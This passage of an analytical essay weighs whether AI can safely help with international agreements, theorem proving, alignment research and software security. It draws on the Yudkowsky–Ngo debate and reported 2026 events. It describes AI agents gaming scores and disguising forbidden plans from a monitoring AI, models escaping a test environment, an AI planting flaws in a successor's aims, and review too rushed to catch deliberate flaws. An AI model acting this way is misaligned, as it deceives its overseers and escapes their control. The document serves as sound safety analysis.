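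Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. None of its four layers limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may develop it, so a company could comply fully and still build a dangerous AI. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law, but for now compliance depends on each company's leaders, who can change. Jensen Huang, one of the six signatories, was no longer Nvidia's chief executive by late November.

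Governments moved at about the same pace. In May, China confirmed that it would hold formal talks with the United States on governing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also says Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

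Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that a human should be involved in any decision by either country to launch a major military operation. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but did not explain how either country would check that the other was complying. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an account from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

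The US acted alone in adopting the measure with the most legal force. On 16 November its Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. China objected and threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. The rules make it harder for some developers to train powerful models, but they leave American companies free to continue and may make China less willing to accept inspections.

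| Step | Who acted | Does it bind anyone? | What would reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Employees of AI companies | No, it is a request to the US government | The government can ignore it |
| White House accord, September | Trump and six companies | Not legally | A company can stop complying |
| US-China dialogue, May to November | The two governments | Neither side has described a means of enforcement | Either government can withdraw |
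| Chip restrictions, November | The US Commerce Department | Yes, those subject to US export rules | The US government can change them |

By late November, the governments had renewed their dialogue at successive meetings, and another summit was due in mid-December. Six months of talks had produced an alert channel and a principle about military decisions, but no limit on training. Yudkowsky's window could be as short as three months. If talks usually move at this pace, the parties need to finish most of the work before anyone has an AI that could destroy the world.

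The 2026 record provides little evidence about whether AI could make agreement easier. The obstacles were mainly conflicting interests, such as American leaders wanting to stay ahead of China, and a better treaty draft does not remove those. Better verification might help, because a government that can detect cheating risks less by agreeing to stop. But it would do little to persuade a government that wants to win the race.

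### How long the protection would last

Most contributions to an agreement have a low U, so people can start on them early. If AIs at 30 on the invented scale can help with verification, for example, that work can begin years before anyone builds an AI at 60. People can also correct mistakes as they go, such as by relaxing a limit if it turns out to be too strict or the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. A group that has released self-copying machines into the open air may not be able to reverse that decision.

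The same freedom lets the protection lapse, so an agreement can be unreliable even if every party to it is quite reliable. Suppose an agreement depends on ten parties, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaving. The chance that all ten stay for a decade is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real departures would not be independent, since one country's exit might cause others to follow or frighten them into staying.

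If the agreement lapses, the parties may have time to restore it before anyone builds a dangerous AI. How much time depends on what they have kept. Companies that have preserved their chips, staff and unfinished models could be ready to resume within weeks, but restarting could take years if chip factories have closed and researchers have moved to other work. A strict agreement therefore leaves more time to repair it, but it is also more expensive to maintain, which gives the parties more reason to leave.

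An agreement does little by itself to change D. An AI that could have killed everyone before the agreement probably still could if someone built and ran it in secret. D might rise if the parties also built up defences and ways to shut down an escaped AI. It might fall if they put an AI in charge of inspections, because an AI with the wrong aims could hide a dangerous project from every government at once. The parties could reduce that risk by using the weakest AI that can do each part of the work and having people check its reports, but people can do this only while the work is slow enough for them to keep up.

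## Proving mathematical theorems

Proving theorems can require far more ability from an AI than helping governments reach an agreement, which requires fairly little. Some conjectures have remained unproved for more than a century despite the efforts of the best mathematicians. But a proof has almost no leverage over whether someone builds a destructive AI. It adds one result to a very large body of mathematics, and people outside the field carry on as before. A computer can check the proof if someone writes it in a suitable language, and its author can withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. The case therefore helps to show whether a task needs a dangerous AI because the task is difficult or because of what its result can do.

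### The 2021 exchange

Early in their conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said that his view ruled out very little, and imagined a case in which aliens would hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as they received a machine-readable proof of the ABC Conjecture. The conjecture is a statement about the prime factors of three whole numbers when two of them add up to the third.

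In that case, he thought, a plausible but uncertain way to save the world would be to try to build a shallow mind that practised on its own and memorised a huge number of patterns from proofs, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. Human mathematicians set themselves goals, such as proving a smaller theorem on the way to a larger one, so something would still have to direct the system's search. He thought an outer program might do this without being able to reason about itself. He modelled this on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go.

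He said that if a proof alone could save the world, this kind of research would "immediately trump everything else". But he named no theorem whose proof would do so, and every world-saving task he could think of seemed to him much more problematic than theorem proving.

Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system, an AI that understands mathematics better than any human but has no goals in the outside world. This worried Yudkowsky more. People prove theorems by reusing abilities that their ancestors needed for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another, so he expected very strong mathematical ability to generalise, eventually as far as taking over the world. He thought this might require a higher level of ability in theorem proving than in other tasks. In his view, an AI at the level of a "village idiot" that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world,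 but he was less sure about one at Einstein's level.

On this view, the minimum dangerous capability (D) depends on both what an AI learned to do and how well it does it. Science is riskier than mathematics because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and often plan experiments, and because people have to judge results that no computer can check.

### An oracle that outputs only proofs

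Arbital describes a more restricted system. In an imaginary dialogue, Alice and Bob think of ways an untrusted AI could escape from a box, and tighten the box each time. They end with an oracle that can output only proofs of theorems people chose in advance. The proofs must follow from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual starting assumptions of modern mathematics. A program checks each proof and then throws it away, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable.

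If the box works, each question lets out about one bit of information, because the oracle either produces a valid proof or doesn't. Four thousand questions would let out at most 500 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. An AI could hardly use that to manipulate people or pass them a dangerous design. But the oracle would not be passively safe, because the AI inside might be extremely capable and safety would depend on the box holding.

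The same restriction makes the oracle nearly useless for stopping anyone else's AI. Arbital finds no obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. Any help the oracle gave to alignment by advancing mathematics would be one small contribution among many. For the same reason, Arbital does not count a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as pivotal. The entry adds that if a reader thought of a spectacularly clever use for the oracle, MIRI would make it a high research priority.

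The forum post *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* tried to refute the claim that mathematical provers would not help at all. A commenter replied that most of the uses assumed that someone could state the problem formally, which was far from trivial and, for some uses, would in practice take a strongly superhuman AI. The poster conceded that perhaps two or three of the uses would be practical with systems people were likely to build in time. Stating the problem formally is a serious obstacle because an oracle can't answer "Is this AI safe?" until someone turns the question into a precise mathematical statement, which may be harder than proving the statement.

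Some theorems would have much more leverage. A proof that contained a fast way to break common encryption could do a lot of damage on the day its author published it. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a result that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), bears on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods. Arbital's oracle would protect against this danger by discarding the proof, which contains the method.

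### What AI systems proved in 2026

AI systems have become much better at mathematics since that conversation. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has four tiers, of which Tier 4 is the hardest. According to systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark consists mostly of private problems with known solutions, and a computer can check most of the final answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that AI systems still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 were solving problems designed so that only top human experts could solve them. The four tiers don't test the ability to write proofs, because a system can reach the right answer without being able to prove it.

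Epoch's newer test uses problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the questions that Paul Erdős posed. In August 2026, 652 of them were open, and Bloom chose the test's 68 conjectures from those he considered most difficult and interesting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) requires an AI to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The AI gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can run programs, delegate work to other AI agents and consult 476,000 mathematics papers, but it has no internet access. The proof checker is in a separate, sealed container, so the AI can't tamper with it.

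Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first run, while four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the set-up, and it solved three more. Retries are very useful here because the checker can verify a correct proof and a failed attempt costs only money. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. If its chance on each attempt was one in three, three independent attempts would give it a 70% chance of at least one success. But 172 attempts on the other problems all failed, so repetition doesn't help much when a problem is beyond the system's ability.

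On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Most of the manuscripts were the work of a model it had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results for roughly 9% of them. It claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI also said that a single agent working from a single prompt had produced almost all of the results.

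The release solved many of the problems in Epoch's Erdős set. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, compared with none in August.

### Which results people have confirmed

Lean can verify that a proof proves the formal statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians were asking about. Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

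People have to check the other results by reading them, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant and only one that had passed a Lean check. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that only about 42% had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, to make the success rate easier to interpret.

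OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 more. Mistakes in mathematics are therefore easy to correct when someone finds them early, though a correction would take much more work if hundreds of later papers had built on the result.

Confirmation of the most famous results varies:

- **The quasi-Riemann hypothesis**, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis, was part of the October release. Human experts have worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
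- **A special case of the Hodge conjecture** still lacked confirmation in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result made his own work simpler, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, as 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports.
- **Navier–Stokes**, a problem about the equations for fluid flow, has a Lean proof from OpenAI. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that it does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean version is a solution.
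- **The existence of Yang–Mills theory**, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, also has a Lean proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that its formal statement was the right one. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released.

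On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. Their Lean proof was 17 million lines long. The next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted it. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that nobody outside the project had yet reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann Hypothesis. But James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

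### Narrow provers and general models

General models produced these results, so the results can't show that mathematical ability can exist without other abilities. A 17-million-line proof is also a very large piece of software, and Epoch's agents could run programs and direct other agents. General models have abilities that proving theorems doesn't require, such as those OpenAI's models used in July to escape a test environment and hack another company.

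Early provers were much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2022 OpenAI described a system, trained to write Lean proofs and combined with a search procedure, that solved two problems based on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, solved three of that year's six Olympiad problems. A year later, a general OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard without using Lean, other tools or the internet, according to a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025).

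The best-known results of 2026 came from general models too. Epoch's first Erdős run included no specialised prover, so it doesn't directly compare the two kinds of system. The general models' lead may also be due in large part to greater investment, since companies can sell a system that writes software and answers questions to far more customers than one that only proves theorems. A narrow prover with the same investment might do much better than AlphaProof. Yudkowsky's suggestion that a shallow prover could solve problems beyond human reach is therefore still open.

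Ngo's hope is also hard to test. In 2021 he took an early language model, GPT-3, as some evidence that an AI could reason without being very agentic. He said he would be much less optimistic if models had to be trained on tasks in complex environments before they could reason. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, points out that companies now also train their models for broad autonomy in the real world. The models' mathematical ability may not depend on that training, but results from models that have had it can't show whether it does.

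The Riemann proof alarmed Yudkowsky. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a post in which Yudkowsky compared it to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is. He expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. Snider, by contrast, thinks it is lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it became broadly autonomous.

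The order helps only if people have enough time to use it, and that time could be short if Yudkowsky is right about the methods. The lack of a catastrophe also does not show that these models are below D, because a model above D would cause no catastrophe if its aims were good enough or its developers managed to contain it.

### Why proofs do not meet the deadline

The difficulty of a task is a poor guide to its leverage, or how much its result could change the world's situation. The mathematics of 2026 is an especially clear example. AI systems solved problems that had defeated generations of mathematicians, but every AI developer remained as free as before to build a destructive AI. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a similar point, that the breakthroughs have not yet affected ordinary life.

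Yudkowsky can accept all of this, because his argument requires something that stops other developers within three months to two years, and proofs do not stop them. Theorem proving has no minimum useful capability (U) for that purpose. No level of mathematical ability or number of results is enough unless someone finds a theorem whose proof would change what developers do. If the same methods speed up AI research, mathematical progress could bring the deadline closer.

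This reply depends on how pressing the deadline is. Someone who thinks each developer poses a very small risk per year has less need for a decisive result, and can welcome difficult work that people can check and withdraw. They would still have to consider what else the AI can do, because the models that produced these proofs can do more than mathematics.

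## Using AI to do alignment research

A good result in alignment research might make the next powerful AI safer, which a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not. Most results in the field are small, such as a training method that makes a model lie less often or a test that exposes one kind of deception, and other researchers can try them, reject them or improve them. One such result changes little, but enough of them could let people build an AI whose aims they have good reason to trust. If an AI too weak to be dangerous could supply those results, developers would not have to rely on a dangerous one first.

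### The 2021 exchange

When Yudkowsky told Ngo that someone would have to use an early AGI for a pivotal act, Ngo suggested that the act could be making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology "in tremendous detail". He hoped that people, if they survived at all, would survive by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he considered lethally dangerous but less so than the alternatives. He thought that anyone who could make an AI safe enough to solve alignment should first carry out some other pivotal act that required less alignment.

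Yudkowsky based this ranking on what the AI has to think about, rather than on whether its product, such as a nanomachine or a research paper, could kill someone. In his view, a problem is dangerous when solving it takes a powerful mind and the subject makes harmful strategies easy to find. An AI that is good at writing AI code could build something smarter than itself, and one with a detailed model of people could manipulate whoever reads its results.

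Ngo felt that these tasks were safer because they involved solving intellectual problems, not achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call it. Ngo later assumed, for the sake of argument, that sufficiently intelligent AIs would pursue goals in the world. He still expected a wide range of intelligence between humans and those AIs, and thought an AI in that range could help solve alignment before anyone built one that decided to take over.

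One reader of the conversation argued that such a space exists. People can already do useful alignment research, but they can't carry out a pivotal act directly, so some range of ability should be enough for superhuman alignment research and not for a pivotal act. The reader accepted that AI might pass through this range very quickly. The argument is convincing for contributions to the field, which people make all the time, but less so for a complete solution, which nobody has found. Alignment research therefore has no single minimum useful capability (U). Running an experiment may require little ability, while working out how to align a superintelligence may require more than the nanomachines do.

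### Leike's minimal viable product

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested starting with a "minimal viable product" for alignment rather than a complete solution. Companies use the term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Here it would be an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AIs, which could then help align their own successors. Leike's reason was that humanity can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and a permanent solution to alignment may not be among those it can solve.

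The proposal lowers U by shortening each step, so the first AI would only have to help align a system somewhat more capable than itself. But it still depends on people judging correctly, at every step, whether the next system is safe to use.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says he thinks AIs will contribute to alignment research in small ways, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He expects AIs to improve AI through the same kind of research and development that people do, and to get better at it gradually, with no crucial threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. If he is right, developers will get a good deal of useful work from AIs before self-improvement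 makes them catastrophically dangerous. He concedes that this doesn't remove the problem, because AIs may also fail to solve something that people could not.

A researcher who commented on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post linking to Leike's proposal, called weak AIs that help with alignment a significant reason for optimism. The researcher warned that delegating the work could fail in "tons of ways" and recommended that people also keep doing it themselves, partly because working hard on a task is a good way to learn how to automate it.

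### Whether checking is easier than producing

If people can reliably tell good alignment research from bad, they can use an AI they don't fully trust for this research. Yudkowsky doubts that they could verify an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verifying a result is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. In a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same claim about academic research, including alignment research.

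Leike also mentions exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and writing your own signature is much easier than telling whether a scribble is yours. Designers make encryption hard to break on purpose, and forgers want false signatures to look real. An AI with the wrong aims could similarly want its flawed research to pass inspection, so experience with honest colleagues may be a poor guide to how easily people could check its work.

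Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that checking could fail even if the AI has no such wish. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a test on a weak, safe model reveals about a stronger one. Developers can't settle that question by giving the stronger model a chance to cause a catastrophe and watching what it does.

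Human researchers make the same kind of mistake. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake, but alignment researchers who were wrong about the safety of one AI might not get the chance to correct theirs. Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes in research done by AIs to be harder to find. Training an AI to win human approval tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they miss. AIs also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as giving a test of hidden aims a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

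Combining results is another fuzzy task, and a large number of papers can make it harder. Suppose ten papers all find that a new AI is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden aim (all figures in this example are invented). Before reading them, a developer thinks scheming is as likely as not. Each paper had a 90% chance of a favourable result if the AI is honest and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are now 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would let a scheming AI pass as easily as an honest one. The chance that the AI is scheming is then about 1 in 21, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would not noticeably reduce it.

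None of this refutes Christiano's claim about relative difficulty. Judging a paper could take a hundredth of the effort of writing it and still be too unreliable for an irreversible decision. Ordinary peer review is not very reliable even when the stakes are low. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run.

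### What automated researchers did in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the kind of alignment work that is easiest to check. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. A trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a run could last up to 48 hours. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic, so these results largely come from a company studying its own models.

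The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. A separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the methods did not eliminate the failures. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

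Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. This comparison favours the agents because their best method was the top scorer out of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. Starting new agent runs from the humans' ideas was a fairer test of the humans' judgement, but this did not improve the results either.

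The agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that had to approve it. These are only the cases the monitoring caught. The AI that confirmed them was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

An early trial in the same paper comes closest to what Leike proposed. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten failures, and the version Anthropic released scored 72%. People had chosen the failures and the audit, so Sonnet did not have to decide what a safe successor would look like.

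Agents did much worse when nobody supplied a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked original authors to grade what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models, plus money for GPUs.

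The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses and dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two projects are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues have published much of the material so that others can judge.

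The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. This gives Christiano some support, because the AI could apparently recognise poor research that it could not improve. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats, although they needed to redesign the experiments.

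Companies report that AI already does much of their research work under supervision. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

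*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work without understanding it. The 26% figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Neither company's figure is specifically about alignment research.

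### When human checking stops being real

Arbital's example of the fifty researchers copied into software and run 10,000 times faster than normal shows how speed can shorten slow, cumulative work. Arbital mentions only decades or centuries of unhurried research, and at that speed a century takes less than four days.

Suppose alignment needs a thousand modest results, which the whole field would take fifty years to produce. No single result is decisive, and someone will probably build a dangerous AI long before the field finishes. If one group gets all thousand in a month, it can use them before anyone catches up, and later work by others matters much less. Speed makes the programme as a whole decisive, even though each result is still modest.

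The gain would be smaller for research that depends on experiments. To an uploaded researcher, one of the 30-minute training runs in Chen and colleagues' study would seem to take about seven months. The fifty could work out a theory very quickly but would then have to wait for computers to run the experiments that test it.

Arbital presents the speed-up as giving the researchers almost unlimited time to check their work, and inside the simulation they could indeed review one another's arguments for centuries. But if the people outside met for an hour to discuss the latest result, almost 14 months would pass for the researchers. The people outside would have to trust the fifty researchers, and trust that the AI had copied them accurately. If the fifty were AIs instead, the people outside would lack even the ordinary reasons for trusting human colleagues.

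Human checking would become superficial at much lower speeds. For example, a laboratory that produces 60 results a week before any speed-up might have 20 reviewers who can each spend 30 hours a week checking results.

| Speed-up | Results per week | Reviewing time for each result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 hours |
| 10 times | 600 | 1 hour |
| 100 times | 6,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10,000 times | 600,000 | 3.6 seconds |

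Reviewers can properly check research only while they have enough time to find a serious fault and the authority to reject the result because of it. Kirgis and colleagues say that an expert needs days to grade one open-ended paper thoroughly. By that standard, these reviewers are already short of time before any speed-up, and at ten times the speed they would mostly be approving work on trust. Research can go much faster before reviewers fall behind if a computer can check the results, as it can with formal proofs. Benchmarks also helped in Chen and colleagues' study, where one person spending a working day on each of the 1,601 methods would have needed more than six years.

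Reviewers could check a random sample of the results. If they examine 1% and always recognise a fault, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 300 faulty results, but only a 1% chance of finding the fault if just one result is faulty. Sampling can therefore reveal that a laboratory has become careless, but it will probably miss a single deliberate flaw. Bodkin and colleagues propose using sampling to test whether people understand the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to stop developing or releasing anything that depended on that work until they could.

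Reviewers already seem stretched. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for code with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for code written with AI. These figures suggest that people are writing at least as many comments in total, but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, and these projects may not resemble work inside the leading companies.

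AIs could do more of the checking. One approach, called scalable oversight, breaks a difficult judgement into easier ones that people can make. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but some of the smaller judgements will still be fuzzy. Existing methods also don't solve the problem of combining results that share hidden assumptions. An AI reviewer trained the same way as the AI researcher may also miss the same mistakes.

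### The same speed-up for capability research

An AI that speeds up alignment research can usually also speed up research on more powerful AI, and Christiano expects both to accelerate. If they accelerate equally, alignment research that was going to finish first is certain to still finish first only if AI shortens every part of the work.

Suppose alignment needs A years of research plus K years of human checking and decisions that AI can't shorten, while building a dangerous AI needs C years of research. If AI makes all the research s times faster, alignment is ready in time only when

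A/s + K < C/s, which means s < (C − A)/K

In an invented example, alignment takes 10 years of research (A) plus one year of checks (K), and the dangerous AI takes 12 years of research (C). At the normal pace, alignment finishes a year before the dangerous AI. If research goes ten times faster but the checks still take a year, alignment takes two years and the dangerous AI takes 1.2, so alignment is almost ten months late. Alignment is late whenever research speeds up by more than a factor of two. Developers could catch up by cutting K, but that would mean dropping the checks.

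The real position may be better or worse than this. Capability research is also slowed by data centre construction and long training runs. But it gets clearer feedback, since developers can usually measure whether a new model is more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that some alignment failures will appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so experiments will be slow and alignment research may fall behind capability research.

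The uploaded researchers avoid this problem only because their operators use the speed-up for alignment and nobody else has it. A company could partly imitate this by reserving its best AI for alignment work, but it would give up a commercial advantage, and its rivals might not do the same.

### U and D for slow and fast research

U is low for slow, checked research. Models available in 2026 can already find useful training methods when people define the failure and the test, and nothing suggests that this work requires the ability to design nanomachines. People can also divide the work among several systems, most of which need no detailed understanding of human psychology. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's ranking for the easier parts of the field, but not for the parts he had most in mind, because no agent has yet shown that it can work out what would make a superintelligence safe.

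The minimum dangerous capability (D) may nevertheless be lower here than in other slow work. An AI that helps to train its successor could leave a flaw in the successor's aims, so that the more capable system does the harm later and the first AI never has to overpower anyone. If D would otherwise be 60 on the invented scale, this opportunity might reduce it to 45, and good checking might raise it most of the way back. An AI at 40 would be passively safe in either case, but its honest mistakes could still lead people to run a dangerous successor.

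An AI would need to be much more capable to do research quickly with no one checking it. It would have to choose the right problems, abandon bad ideas and judge how far to trust its evidence, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could not do. D would also be lower than in the slow case, because an AI with the wrong aims would need to deceive hardly anyone. U is then very likely above D, as Yudkowsky said. U can be below D if the research is slow, but slow research may take longer than the three months to two years in his window, so people would have to do most of it before the window opens.

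## Finding and repairing flaws in the world's software

A report of a software flaw helps programmers repair it, but it also shows attackers where to break in. Most results in alignment research are of little use to attackers, but the two kinds of work are otherwise alike. Protecting the world's software takes many thousands of small repairs by people in separate projects and companies. No single repair is decisive, and if one causes trouble, its makers can usually withdraw it. So if the minimum useful capability (U) and the minimum dangerous capability (D) are close together here, the reason can't be a decisive step.

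### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software is supposed to prevent, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. After somebody finds one, other people have to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is, a step security teams call triage. Someone then reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and release a repair, known as a patch. Users are protected only once they install the patch.

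Many companies run old versions of their software, so someone often has to rewrite a patch to fit those versions before it can be installed. IBM and Red Hat have done this for more than 400 flaws they found in widely used Java libraries, and Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a Red Hat manager who considers this rewriting "the real work".

By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn what to look for.

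AI speeds up the early stages most. In October 2026 OpenAI set AI agents to work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and underlies Android. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. They ended with 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and they drafted a patch for each. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at $1.2 million.

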